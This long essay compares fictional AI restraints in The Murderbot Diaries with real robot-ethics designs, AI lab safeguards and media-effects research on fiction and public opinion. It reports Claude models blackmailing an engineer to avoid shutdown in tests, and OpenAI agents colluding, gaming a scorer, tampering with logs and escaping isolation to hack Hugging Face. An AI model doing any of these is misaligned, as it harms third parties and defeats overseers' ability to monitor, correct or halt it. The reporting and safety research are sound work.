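Arkin's governor mostly checks actions against rules. The British roboticist Alan Winfield tried judging them by their predicted results. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a robot that runs a simulation of itself and its surroundings. Every half second, the simulator can test about 30 possible movements, projecting each one ten seconds ahead and estimating the outcome for the robot and anyone nearby. The robot's ordinary controller can drive without the simulator, which runs alongside it and intervenes when necessary.

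The researchers score each outcome from 0, which is safe, to 10, which is fatal. Let *h*(*a*) be the harm to the human if the robot takes action *a*, and *r*(*a*) the harm to the robot. Their decision rule is then:

- if *h*(*a*) is the same for every action, choose an action with a low *r*(*a*);
- otherwise, choose the action with the lowest *h*(*a*), whatever it does to the robot.

Winfield and colleagues point out how closely this matches Asimov's First Law. They don't claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical.

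They tested the idea with small wheeled robots on a floor with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. Robot A had the simulator. Robot H, which could not detect the hole, stood in for a human. On its own, A drove around the hole every time. In every run where H headed for the hole, A left its route, moved into H's path so that H turned aside, and then continued to its goal.

Then they added a second stand-in, H2, at the same distance from the hole. Over 33 runs, A saved at least one of the two in about 58 per cent and both in 9 per cent. It saved neither in roughly 14 runs. In one run that the researchers describe in detail, A tried to rescue both and reached neither in time. When A succeeded, it was usually helped by luck, because small differences in timing led it to detect one robot's danger first. Asimov's Speedy has a similar problem at the selenium pool, where two equal pressures keep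 it going in circles.

In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield argued that engineers can build a robot that considers consequences because a simulation can estimate them. He found it much harder to see how to build one that follows duties. Arkin's governor is a partial answer, since its prohibitions are duties. But lawyers and diplomats had already written those prohibitions for soldiers, and nobody has written equivalent ones for a household robot.

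*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes a formal check of a model of Winfield's design. The check confirmed that the model chooses actions that keep humans safe from harm whenever it can. Somebody must set the priorities before the check, and the simple ranking it uses would work poorly in a home, where a robot might have to choose between protecting a person's privacy and reporting a problem.

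### One rescue in both designs

Suppose a worker is walking backwards towards an open mine shaft, and a nearby robot has three options. The scores below are invented and use Winfield's scale.

| Robot's action | Harm to the worker | Harm to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | 10 | 0 |
| Shout a warning | 6 | 0 |
| Step into the worker's path | 3 | 4 |

Under Winfield's rule, the robot compares the scores 10, 6 and 3. Because they differ, it picks the action with the lowest, which is to step into the worker's path. The robot's own score of 4 doesn't affect the choice. The worker gets a bruise and the robot gets a dent.

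Arkin's governor would not evaluate this case, because it checks only proposals to use lethal force. Suppose an engineer adapts it to check every movement, with a single prohibition against bumping into people. If the planning software proposes stepping into the worker's path, the evidential reasoner determines that a collision is likely, the constraint reasoner matches this to the prohibition, and the governor blocks the move. If the software proposes holding position, no prohibition applies and the robot stands still. The worker falls in both cases, unless the software also proposes shouting, which would reduce the harm to 6.

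Adding an obligation to protect workers would not help, because the governor checks prohibitions first and never sets one aside. Someone would have to write an exception for rescues. Slocombe and Dennis describe a later variant that partly addresses this problem, in which the governor can request more options from the planning software if every option proposed leaves a person in too much danger.

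The comparison is a little unfair to Arkin. A veto is a good safeguard for an armed drone because doing nothing is usually safe, but it's the most dangerous choice when someone needs rescuing from a mine shaft. The governor module in Wells's "Compulsory" is worse than either design, because it would punish a SecUnit for making the rescue.

Winfield's rule has its own weakness, which appears if the scores change. Say that shouting leaves the worker with a harm of 4 and costs the robot nothing, while blocking the path leaves the worker with a harm of 3 and wrecks the robot, a score of 10. The rule still picks blocking, so it destroys a robot to save someone a slightly worse bruise. A designer could instead have the robot minimise a weighted total,

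*w* × *h*(*a*) + *r*(*a*),

where *w* is how many points of damage to the robot one point of harm to the worker is worth. Shouting then costs 4*w* and blocking costs 3*w* + 10, so the robot blocks only if *w* is greater than 10. At exactly 10 the two options tie, and the robot has no reason to prefer either. Weighing the harms removes an absurd result and brings back the possibility of Speedy's deadlock.

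### The case against an ethics module

Winfield later doubted that anyone should put ethical decision-making into robots that can hurt people. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) had two humanoid robots play a version of the shell game. One stood in for a woman who had to choose between two buttons without knowing which was right. The other, her assistant, had the correct answer and could predict from her movements which button she was heading for. It could do nothing, go to either button, or point at either one.

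As an ethical robot, the assistant pointed out the right button whenever the human headed for the wrong one. The researchers then changed a single line of code, and it became competitive, going to the right button whatever she did. Another change to the same line made it aggressive, and it directed her away from the right button. This aggressive version needed little more than a minus sign, which made the robot look for the outcome with the highest value of −*q* instead of *q*, the outcome's value to the human. It used the same predictions about what she wanted and how she would respond.

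Vanderelst and Winfield list three ways a robot with ethical rules could end up behaving unethically outside a laboratory. A manufacturer could build in unethical behavior for profit, as Volkswagen did with its diesel emissions. A user or engineer could choose bad settings, by mistake or on purpose. A hacker could change the rules, perhaps for a whole fleet of driverless cars. They consider hacking the most serious risk and doubt that encryption would stop a determined attacker. They also call for regulation, since people remain responsible for what robots do.

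Slocombe and Dennis summarise the objection by calling a separate ethics module a "single point of failure", a part whose failure brings down the whole system. Designers keep the module simple so that they can check it, but this simplicity also makes it an obvious target.

Vanderelst and Winfield's experiment adds little to the argument, and they themselves call the result "hardly surprising". A hacker can also attack a robot that has no ethics module. They answer that turning such a robot into a weapon would take much more work, but that depends on what the robot can already do. A driverless car has to predict where pedestrians will walk in order to avoid them, so it has much of what an attacker would need even without an ethics module.

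The shell-game robot also differs from Murderbot, which still has a fairly decent character of its own after it disables its module. The shell-game robot has only the value it is programmed to seek, so if someone corrupts that value, nothing else in the robot resists the change. The combat override module is the closest match among the devices in the books.

### Training in place of a module

Developers control today's AI models largely through training rather than through a separate component that judges their actions. They first train a model on an enormous amount of text to predict how a text continues. Then they train it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. All of this changes the numbers that make up the model, and none of those numbers is a separate governor that somebody could disable. In Slocombe and Dennis's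 terms, training acts on what a machine conceives and desires, while Arkin's governor acts on what it performs.

Some developers write down the character they want a model to have. Anthropic does this in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values it wants its model, Claude, to hold and is used in training. Anthropic admits that Claude may not always live up to it. The company in Wells's books never attempts anything similar, because it wants a SecUnit to obey and doesn't care what the SecUnit wants.

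*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines a failure of safety training in earlier Claude models. In tests that placed them in a fictional dilemma at work, the models sometimes took actions such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, concluded that the models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. When a model had to act as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on. It treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in that story might. The researchers think it most likely picked up these expectations from science fiction.

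Kutasov and colleagues had a model write new stories in which an AI behaves well. None of the stories was about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations, with narration that explained the character's reasons and state of mind. Training on about 12,000 of these stories, along with documents about the constitution, cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with training on the documents alone. The best result from this approach came from a large mixture of documents and stories, which lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The researchers don't know whether the stories need to model good mental health, as theirs did, or whether any stories about kind AIs would work.

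Other methods did better on the test. Training on examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas lowered the misbehaviour rate only from 22 to 15 per cent, but examples that also included good reasons lowered it to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advised a person facing a dilemma did at least as well.

The experiments are good evidence that stories can change how a model behaves, but weaker evidence that science fiction caused the blackmail. New stories might help even if the model had learned the behavior from news reports or online arguments about dangerous AI. A direct test would compare models trained with and without science fiction. The experiments also used older and mostly smaller models. Still, if Kutasov and colleagues are right, science fiction can affect AI control by changing how models behave, even if it doesn't change public opinion.

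### Layers around the model

Because training is unreliable, developers add controls outside the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes controls for research, employee use and public release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

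During research, OpenAI trains its models in isolated computing environments without live internet access. To find weaknesses in these environments, it has teams of its own models try to escape. Monitors track everything its most capable research models do. If one of these models reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and automatically pauses the work. A system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. The output of the most capable research models also stops if Control Room becomes unavailable.

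OpenAI's arrangement treats a lack of response from the safeguard as a reason to stop. In Wells's fiction, by contrast, the company's SecUnit carries on when its governor module stops working, and HubSystem continues to operate as if it were in control.

Before employees can use a model more widely, OpenAI tests its behaviour and checks that monitors can catch unsafe actions. The model then has access to the internet and company systems when employees use it, so its isolation ends well before public release. Outside parties test the most capable models before release.

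Some monitoring of real AI systems goes further than anything a governor module does. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, includes plans to expand chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the reasoning a model writes out as it works. HubSystem can log a SecUnit's rude remark but never detects the resentment behind it. However, written reasoning is not a complete record of what happens inside a model, so this comparison slightly overstates what real monitors can detect.

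OpenAI does not claim that its isolation is unbreakable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes a full safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a training run is safe enough, as something the company is still working towards. Much of the scheme also relies on the company to police itself. For example, OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group handles disagreements among staff about whether to make an incident public.

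### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI strengthened these controls after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability called ExploitGym. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the company had reduced the models' safeguards to test them fully, and that nobody told the agents to target Hugging Face. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

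OpenAI asked outside researchers to investigate its agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

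In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated from the others, used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on the test. Within four hours, they had a method of cheating that worked on every task. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the results. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of this effort.

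According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a company's account of the METR report, the investigators concluded that the agents were trying to understand how the scorer worked, like students who break into an examiner's office to find out how the marking is done. That motive is very different from a demand for freedom, though it doesn't make the incident any less serious for Hugging Face.

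The agents worked at the problem for days, and some of their actions were deceptive. Greenblatt writes that they tried to tamper with logs, and noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. An investigation that relied only on those records could have reached the wrong conclusion.

The agents did not all behave alike. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, as posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes one that noticed what another agent was doing, judged it malicious and refused to take part. One reader there proposed honouring the agent that refused by name. Another criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms on the investigators and then taking credit for an independent investigation.

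EconoTimes reports that in September, OpenAI's monitors caught a research model exploiting a human configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated and fixed the error.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents built by the leading AI companies did things their users had not wanted, escaped from tests or made up results. The count doesn't show how often such incidents happen, and agents carry out an enormous number of tasks without trouble. It also leaves out incidents that nobody noticed, as a count of rogue SecUnits would.

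### Where Wells informs and where she misleads

The single restraining device is the most misleading part of *The Murderbot Diaries*. Murderbot frees itself by disabling one module, and nobody notices for four years. A real model that doesn't behave as trained still faces access limits, monitoring and people who can halt it. A reader who pictures one chip will worry about whether it can fail, but it is more useful to ask whether several safeguards can fail together. Wells gives a good example in Ganaka Pit, where every SecUnit, bot and drone depended on one security system. Separate safeguards can share a similar weakness if, for example, they all rely on the same log.

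The books are more informative about hidden wishes. Tlacey's ComfortUnit wants her dead, but nobody could learn this by watching it obey her. Kutasov and colleagues found a comparable problem when they trained a model on dilemmas similar to those in their test. The model did much better on the test but no better in separate audits. They warn that such training makes misbehaviour harder to detect without removing much of it. But the models they studied were less consistent than the ComfortUnit, which has one steady grievance. One model misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Unlike the ComfortUnit, a model may have no single secret wish to discover.

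False compliance, where a machine appears to obey while doing something else, is also realistic up to a point. Murderbot edits HubSystem's records to hide its rescue of Sekai, and the ExploitGym agents tried to alter logs to hide their cheating. Both cases show the risk of letting a system write the records its supervisors will read. But Murderbot pretends to obey because it would be destroyed if discovered, so a reader could easily conclude that only a frightened or resentful machine would deceive anyone. The ExploitGym agents apparently needed no motive beyond working towards a score.

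Wells is right to treat capture by outsiders as a separate danger from rebellion. GrayCris's combat override and the rival mine's malware are both examples of the hacking that worried Vanderelst and Winfield, and in both cases a SecUnit with good intentions would still have been dangerous. The early books prepare readers less well for what happened at Hugging Face, where the agents were the intruders. Murderbot hacks constantly, but usually to protect someone, so readers side with it. Trouble also spreads between machines through malware in the books, whereas the ExploitGym agents spread it by posting messages, which another agent could read and decline to act on.

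The books may be most useful on the subject of owner misuse. The governor module enforces whatever its owner orders, and the real designs have the same limitation. Arkin's governor applies whatever rules somebody loads into it, and the formal check of Winfield's robot takes the robot's priorities as given. Restraining the owner takes outside pressure, as it did with GrayCris, and California sued OpenAI in November 2026. But GrayCris is a poor model for OpenAI, because GrayCris kills people on purpose and OpenAI was running a safety test. The rental company, which buys cheaply and checks too little, is a better example of how an owner can do harm without meaning to kill anyone.

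Machines break free in a single moment almost only in fiction. Murderbot escaped control when it hacked its governor module. The break-in at Hugging Face had no such moment. Agents found a way to cheat, shared it, and went further over several days, while their models still ran on computers that OpenAI could switch off. There was also no single machine to break free, because a model can run as 1,200 agents at once, and halting one leaves the others running and the model unchanged.

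A loss of control need not be permanent. In September OpenAI stopped the work, looked for the cause and started again. The company in the books could have done the same after Ganaka Pit, but it apparently never looked at the recordings.

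## How stories enter people's thinking about AI

Someone who reads *All Systems Red* may come away with ideas about what it takes to control a machine, even though the book teaches nothing about how OpenAI monitors its agents. Media researchers have proposed several ways this could happen. A person might pick up a view from thousands of hours of television, become absorbed in one good story, answer a question with the first example that comes to mind, or borrow a film's title because everybody knows it. These explanations lead to different predictions, and some don't require the person to believe the story.

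### Cultivation

Cultivation is the theory that long exposure to repeated media portrayals moves people's beliefs towards them. George Gerbner and four colleagues explain it in a chapter of Bryant and Zillmann's *Media Effects* (2002). In their research project, which began in 1967, they record what television drama shows in a sample week each year. They then survey people about the real world, without mentioning any programme, and compare the answers of heavy viewers with those of light viewers of similar age, education and income.

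Gerbner and colleagues use violence as their standard example. At least half of television characters are involved in some violence each week, while fewer than 1 per cent of Americans are victims of violent crime in a year. Heavy viewers tend to overestimate how many people encounter violence, and they can also be more suspicious of others. Among Americans with some college education, 28 per cent of light viewers and 43 per cent of heavy viewers scored high on an index of mistrust. Among those who had not been to college, 53 per cent of both light and heavy viewers did. The gap between the two education groups was therefore 25 points among light viewers and 10 among heavy viewers, which Gerbner and colleagues interpret as television pulling different groups towards a common outlook.

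The theory would be wrong if heavy viewers' beliefs were no closer to television's picture than those of comparable light viewers. A 1978 study in England came close to finding this for violence. Gerbner and colleagues reply that British programmes contained little violence and that American ones filled only about 15 per cent of screen time. This is a fair answer, because the theory depends on repeated portrayals. They attribute weak results in the Netherlands to a different cause, which is that heavy viewers there watched more informational programmes. But the theory is hard to test if every disappointing result can be explained afterwards.

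Where researchers find a link between viewing and beliefs, it is weak. The typical correlation is *r* = 0.10, which means that differences in viewing account for about 1 per cent of the variation in beliefs (*r*² = 0.01). Gerbner and colleagues argue that a shift this small can still decide an election. They add that comparing light viewers with heavy viewers understates television's effect, because even light viewers may watch several hours a day. That may be true, but the comparison can't confirm it.

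The measurements are also rough. *Cultivation Theory and Research*, Potter's (1994) critique of the theory's methods, states the theory's prediction in terms of viewers who "say they are exposed" to more television, and viewers may misreport how much they watch. Suspicious people might also stay at home and watch more television, rather than becoming suspicious by watching it. Which comes first matters to anyone asking whether films make people afraid of AI, although Gerbner and colleagues call the question "misleading and irrelevant" because people are born into a world that already has television.

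Gerbner's theory also concerns the whole output of television over many years, so it would predict little effect from ten episodes of *Murderbot*. The effect depends on consistent portrayals, and film AIs are villains only about half the time, so the theory doesn't clearly predict that heavy viewers will fear AI.

### Transportation

A single story may be enough to change a reader's beliefs if it absorbs them. Transportation is the degree to which a person is absorbed in a story. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, describe it as a combination of imagery, emotion and focused attention, and developed a questionnaire to measure it. They predicted that more absorbed readers would hold beliefs closer to those the story implied.

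Green and Brock ran four experiments, the largest with 274 people, to test whether absorption in a story changes readers' minds. More absorbed readers agreed more with the story and thought better of its protagonists. In one experiment, they also found fewer false notes in it. But people who already agree with a story may find it easier to enjoy, so measuring absorption can't show that it changes anyone's mind. In the fourth experiment, Green and Brock therefore varied absorption by giving people different reading instructions. Readers who were less absorbed agreed less with the story, and this result is the best support for the theory.

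Telling readers that a story was fact or fiction generally made no difference. Knowing that Murderbot is invented may therefore do little to stop readers from absorbing the books' ideas. The effect may not last, though. Green and Appel (2024), who review later research on transportation, write that stories change people "at least temporarily". Someone who worries about AI after seeing a film may have stopped worrying by the time they answer a poll.

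### Ease of recall

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. The consumer researcher L. J. Shrum used this habit to explain cultivation. He argued that heavy viewers have more television examples ready in memory and use them as a shortcut. According to Gerbner and colleagues, most of Shrum's studies found that heavy viewers were quicker to give the answers that cultivation predicts. Their speed suggests that they did not have to search for an answer, and that television may strengthen attitudes without changing them.

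Shrum, Wyer and O'Guinn (1998) studied how television influences beliefs in two studies using priming, which means bringing an idea to mind just before a person answers a question. They concluded that television has this influence because people fail to discount examples that came from it. A viewer can know that a courtroom drama is fictional and still think of it when estimating how many trials end in a confession. If this is right, reminding viewers where an example came from should weaken its effect.

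That seems to contradict Green and Brock's finding that labelling a story as fiction did very little, but both could be right. Readers see a label before they become absorbed in the story, while Shrum's account concerns the moment they answer, when they may have forgotten the label.

Shrum's account requires heavy viewers to recall examples more easily, but Busselle (1997) found no such relationship in a thesis. He did find signs that people who could think of examples more easily gave higher estimates. Ease of recall may well affect people's answers even if the number of hours they watch doesn't determine what they recall, so one memorable film might matter more than many hours of forgettable viewing.

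### Film titles as shorthand

Someone who mentions Frankenstein in an argument about science might be frightened, joking, or using the name as shorthand for scientists who go too far. In *Science fiction fears?*, Hughes and Kitzinger (2008) looked for these differences in 20 British focus groups with 133 participants. The groups discussed genetically modified crops, stem cells and cloning, and nanotechnology (engineering on an extremely small scale), but not AI. Together, they named more than 40 books and films that seemed relevant.

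Participants could use the same reference for opposite purposes. One brought up Frankenstein to describe a fear of cloning. Another laughed at the phrase "Frankenstein foods" because it made her think of monster carrots chasing people down the street. Two people who had seen *The Boys from Brazil*, in which a scientist tries to produce another Hitler by cloning, found it more reassuring than worrying. One took it to mean that upbringing matters and that nobody could really reproduce such a man.

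If people use story titles mainly as shorthand, a title is little guide to how afraid the speaker is. It would count against this view if people most feared the technologies they linked most strongly to fiction, or if they treated the plots as fact. Hughes and Kitzinger found nearly the opposite of the first pattern. Participants linked nanotechnology to fiction most strongly and worried about it least. GM crops worried them most, but when pressed for stories about such crops, several groups could name little beyond *The Day of the Triffids* and Jack and the Beanstalk. Their objections were about large companies, food safety and the public's lack of any say.

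The comparison of three technologies shows that more science fiction doesn't always mean more fear. It doesn't show that fiction calms people, because three technologies are too few and most participants knew very little about nanotechnology. Participants also took hopeful fiction more seriously than frightening fiction. They pointed out that *Star Trek* had flip phones before anyone could buy one, but they found killer nanobots funny.

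One exception was a discussion group of Muslim women who did worry about nanotechnology. They connected fictional machines that identify people on sight with the suspicion they had faced since the attacks of 11 September 2001, so they used the films to describe a danger they already knew. People in another group drew their whole idea of human cloning from films, were unsure whether one film was a true story, and ended by asking scientists to educate them. Hughes and Kitzinger found this confusion, which critics of science fiction often expect, in one group out of 20.

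### Sixty interviews in Budapest

*Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pintér, 2026) examines similar questions about AI through interviews with 60 Hungarian students aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest. The researchers interviewed 30 students between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and the other 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. They excluded anyone who studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics or who worked in IT. Only 15 of the 60 students said they liked science fiction.

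Interviewers asked the students to imagine a very good and a very bad future involving AI and robots, however unlikely. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the students expected to happen. Asking both questions distinguishes what people can picture from what they think is probable.

When students described bad futures, they used familiar plots about robot uprisings, machine dictatorships and people with nothing left to do. Many named *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. About a third used a title as shorthand and assumed that the interviewer would understand, including one student who answered "Like the Matrix!" when asked for a distant negative future.

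The students' descriptions of good futures were mostly short and vague. Healthcare would improve, or robots would do the washing-up. In one student's ideal future, everything in the house would work like a robot vacuum cleaner. The students thought of very few hopeful works of science fiction. Some described a good future in detail, often by extending technology they already knew, but these futures tended to look much like the present with fewer chores.

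Vicsek and Pintér call this difference an "imagination gap". The students wanted good futures but lacked a narrative template for them. A narrative template is a familiar plot that people use to imagine or describe an unfamiliar situation. It provides the characters, the order of events and the moment when things go wrong, so the speaker only has to fill in details. More than half of the students said the negative future was easier to talk about. Fewer said the positive one was, and the researchers suspect that some of these students were being hopeful about their own abilities as well as about the future.

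Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without prompting. Only eight said it had not influenced them. Seven of those eight mentioned it, about the same proportion as among the students who admitted its influence (43 of 52). The eight may have been unaware of its influence, or mentioning a film may be poor evidence of being influenced by it, as the British focus groups suggest.

### Imagining without expecting

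The student who said "Like the Matrix!" explained later in her interview that *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner* were the first things she had thought of, but that on reflection she did not expect the future to turn out that way.

Most people could describe how a ghost behaves, down to the cold draught and the creaking stairs, without believing in ghosts. Films likewise supply plenty of plots for describing an event, but judging whether it will happen takes some reason to think the plot applies to the real world.

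Still, most of the students thought the stories contained "a little bit of truth" that the film-makers had exaggerated, and that milder versions of the same problems might be real. Only six called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and two called it highly realistic. They typically placed the extreme versions 100 to 200 years away, so they could take a machine uprising half seriously without feeling that anyone needed to act now. A few reacted against the films' negativity and became more positive about AI, which Vicsek and Pintér call a boomerang effect.

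Some students referred to films they had never seen. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one said. Another had picked up the idea of a machine takeover from other people and from jokes online. This complicates research on cultivation and transportation. A survey that compares people who watch science fiction with people who don't would count such students as unexposed, and nobody can be absorbed in a film they haven't watched. If the plot also reaches people through jokes, these comparisons may miss part of its influence.

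The template may also limit the kinds of relationship with machines that people can imagine. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of earlier research, describes media scholar Luke Goode's argument that AI stories often present machines as either serving people or enslaving them. Several answers in the Budapest interviews fit this pattern. One student imagined a bad future in which robots oppress humans, and another imagined a good future in which they "are there to serve and help us". Neither student described a machine with some authority within firm limits, which is closer to what developers are trying to build.

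### What the interviews cannot establish

Answers from sixty students in one city can show that a way of thinking exists, but not how common it is among Hungarians or people elsewhere. The students were young and educated, and older people may have grown up with fewer dystopian stories. Nearly all the students' references were to Western films, so people in a country with different popular stories might answer differently.

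The interviews also can't show that science fiction caused the imagination gap. With or without films, disasters may be easier to describe because they have a beginning and a victim, while a world in which things go well has no obvious starting point. Pintér points out that the fears in these films are much older than the genre, and compares runaway AI with Pandora's box. The question may also have influenced the answers, since asking for a terrible future with robots is close to asking for the plot of a science fiction film.

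To distinguish between some of these explanations, researchers could give one group detailed stories about a good future with AI, then ask both that group and a comparison group to invent a new one. If the first group struggled as much as the second, a shortage of templates would be a poor explanation for the gap.

### After ChatGPT

In the first wave, many students had never knowingly used advanced AI. Several had tried assistants such as Siri, but didn't consider them real AI. They often relied mainly on fiction when thinking about AI. By the second wave, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they talked more about misinformation, jobs and unfair automated decisions. Several said their views had changed over time.

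Using AI did not make everyone less afraid of it. Some students thought that such a fluent chatbot made the films more plausible, while others thought it showed how much the films exaggerated. Students' views of AI creativity changed more clearly. In the first wave, students often assumed that AI would not produce real art for a long time, if ever. By the second wave, that assumption had largely disappeared, and some students worried that AI was already taking over artistic work.

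Because each wave of interviews involved different people, the comparison can't show that using ChatGPT changed any particular student. News coverage had also changed a great deal between the waves. Chatbots also give users experience of only one kind of AI. Someone who has asked ChatGPT for help with an essay has learned something about its mistakes but has never seen anyone monitor an agent or shut one down, so fiction may still be one of the few sources of ideas about how that works. The second wave also ended more than a year before the break-in at Hugging Face, which gave people a real example of AI agents getting past their controls.

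### Thinking about an off switch

None of these researchers asked about governor modules or off switches, so applying their work to either is inference. Suppose a pollster asks people whether anyone could stop an advanced AI that misbehaved.

Cultivation theory would predict that heavy television viewers picture control of AI the way television usually shows it. If television usually shows a single device that fails, heavy viewers should be more likely than comparable light viewers to imagine a chip or a plug and to doubt that it would work. Many of the best-known stories have such a device, but nobody seems to have counted how often it appears across television as a whole, so this prediction is only a guess.

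The effect of transportation depends on the story. Someone absorbed in *The Murderbot Diaries* might object to the switch itself, after several books narrated by a character who hated its governor module. *Terminator 2* might instead lead an absorbed viewer to accept the switch but worry that people will use it too late. Since absorbed readers find fewer false notes, the Murderbot reader may also never wonder why the company had no second safeguard. These effects should be weaker in a reader who found the book boring.

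People remember shutdowns that go wrong, such as the one in which HAL begs Bowman to stop, more easily than they remember an engineer routinely ending a process. If this ease of recall shapes their views of AI control, people who think of HAL first should give gloomier answers to questions about it. Reminding them just before they answer that HAL is fictional should make their answers less gloomy. If the reminder changed nothing, this explanation would look doubtful.

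When a pollster asks about AI, some people might reply "Skynet". The pollster would have to ask what they meant before recording the answer as fear, because they may be joking or raising a concern about military AI that has nothing to do with off switches.

Even people who think a machine revolt is impossible may find it easier to imagine AI control failing than working. Most of them could describe an AI breaking its restraint, because they know the plot. Far fewer could describe oversight that works, where someone reads a log, notices that an agent has access to files it doesn't need, and removes the access before anything happens. They might therefore ask for a better off switch without thinking to ask who reads the logs. The Murderbot stories offer an unusual account of what happens after a governor module fails, but the company that owns Murderbot doesn't show readers what good oversight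 looks like.

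## What surveys and experiments have found

Once launched, autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without further human input. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and critics of the campaign accuse it of exploiting fears that come from films. If the critics are right, either the name or a reminder of the films should be enough to make people more hostile to the weapons.

### Testing the "killer robots" label

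Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested whether the phrase "killer robots" and reminders of science fiction affect people's views of autonomous weapons. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and compared views of the weapons with and without the phrase. Half the sample said which hit science fiction films and series they had seen before answering questions about the weapons, and the other half did so afterwards. Young and Carpenter published the results in 2018 and summarised them for Good Authority, a political science site.

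Neither the label nor the reminder made a statistically significant difference in the sample as a whole. Carpenter had also found in an earlier survey that the label did not change opinion. Calling the movement for a ban the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" did not change support for it either.

These results rule out a large effect but not a small one. Suppose each person is simply for or against the weapons, and opinion is roughly even. With 500 people in each half of the sample, the margin of error on the gap between the halves is

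1.96 × √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500) ≈ 0.062,

or about six percentage points. A reminder that raised opposition by three points would probably have gone unnoticed.

Young and Carpenter did find that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and more opposed still if they had answered the film questions first. This held only for the most devoted fans. The effect among them was strong, according to the summary, which gives no figure.

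Young and Carpenter chose at random who got the film questions first, so the reminder could well have caused the extra opposition among fans. But people chose for themselves how much science fiction to watch, so fans may have been more wary of armed robots for some other reason. Fans were also a small part of the sample. If there were 100 of them, 50 in each half, the margin of error for the difference between the halves would be about 20 percentage points.

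Young and Carpenter also asked people to explain their views. Most gave moral or tactical reasons, and only a few mentioned science fiction. People don't always know where their fears come from, but someone could have these reasons without seeing a Terminator film.

### Carpenter and Horowitz on measuring opinion

Public opinion matters in this debate partly because of the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that refers to the "dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch cited it in arguing for a ban on autonomous weapons. Carpenter's earlier survey seemed to support the argument, since about 55 per cent of Americans opposed the weapons.

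The political scientist Michael Horowitz suspected that the answer depended on the context. When he asked a similar question with no context, 48 per cent were opposed and 38 per cent in favour. Support was higher among other respondents, who were told that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. This is an example of framing, or presenting an issue so that some aspects stand out more than others. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say the weapons violated the public conscience.

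Carpenter objected that Horowitz had tested only the weapons' attractions. He had not asked anyone to imagine the weapons malfunctioning or killing civilians, worries that people in her own survey had raised unprompted. She also argued that conscience concerns what people think is right, and that Horowitz had effectively asked respondents to "turn their consciences off" and consider military need.

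Horowitz replied that he had never claimed to measure conscience. He had left out the drawbacks because Carpenter had already shown that people were opposed, and he wanted to see how firm their opposition was. He added that few people know much about autonomous weapons, so those asked without context may give an opinion they have only just formed. Someone who dislikes all weapons would also count as an opponent of autonomous ones.

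Carpenter is right that evidence from favourable scenarios can't show where opinion would settle after a fair debate. But Horowitz's point about newly formed opinions raises a serious problem for studying the effect of fiction. If a sentence about protecting troops can change someone's answer, a film might too, and a later news report might reverse the effect.

*Algorithmic Aversion?*, a later study, included the kind of drawback that Carpenter had found missing from Horowitz's scenarios. In June 2022, researchers asked 999 Americans to choose between two drones for a strike on a suspected insurgent camp. A human pilot would select the target for one drone, and a computer program would for the other. When given no information about mistakes, only 7 per cent of respondents chose the autonomous drone.

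The researchers told a second group that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, and this doubled the odds of choosing the autonomous one. They told a third group that the piloted drone was slightly more likely to do so, and the odds rose another tenfold. Starting from 7 per cent, these increases imply support of roughly 13 per cent in the second group and about 60 per cent in the third.

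Telling another group that military officers would be accountable for unlawful deaths made no significant difference. In a separate survey of 300 people, participants guessed on average that an autonomous drone had a 55 per cent risk of choosing the wrong target, compared with 37 per cent for a piloted one. Those who thought the risks were about equal still tended to prefer the piloted drone.

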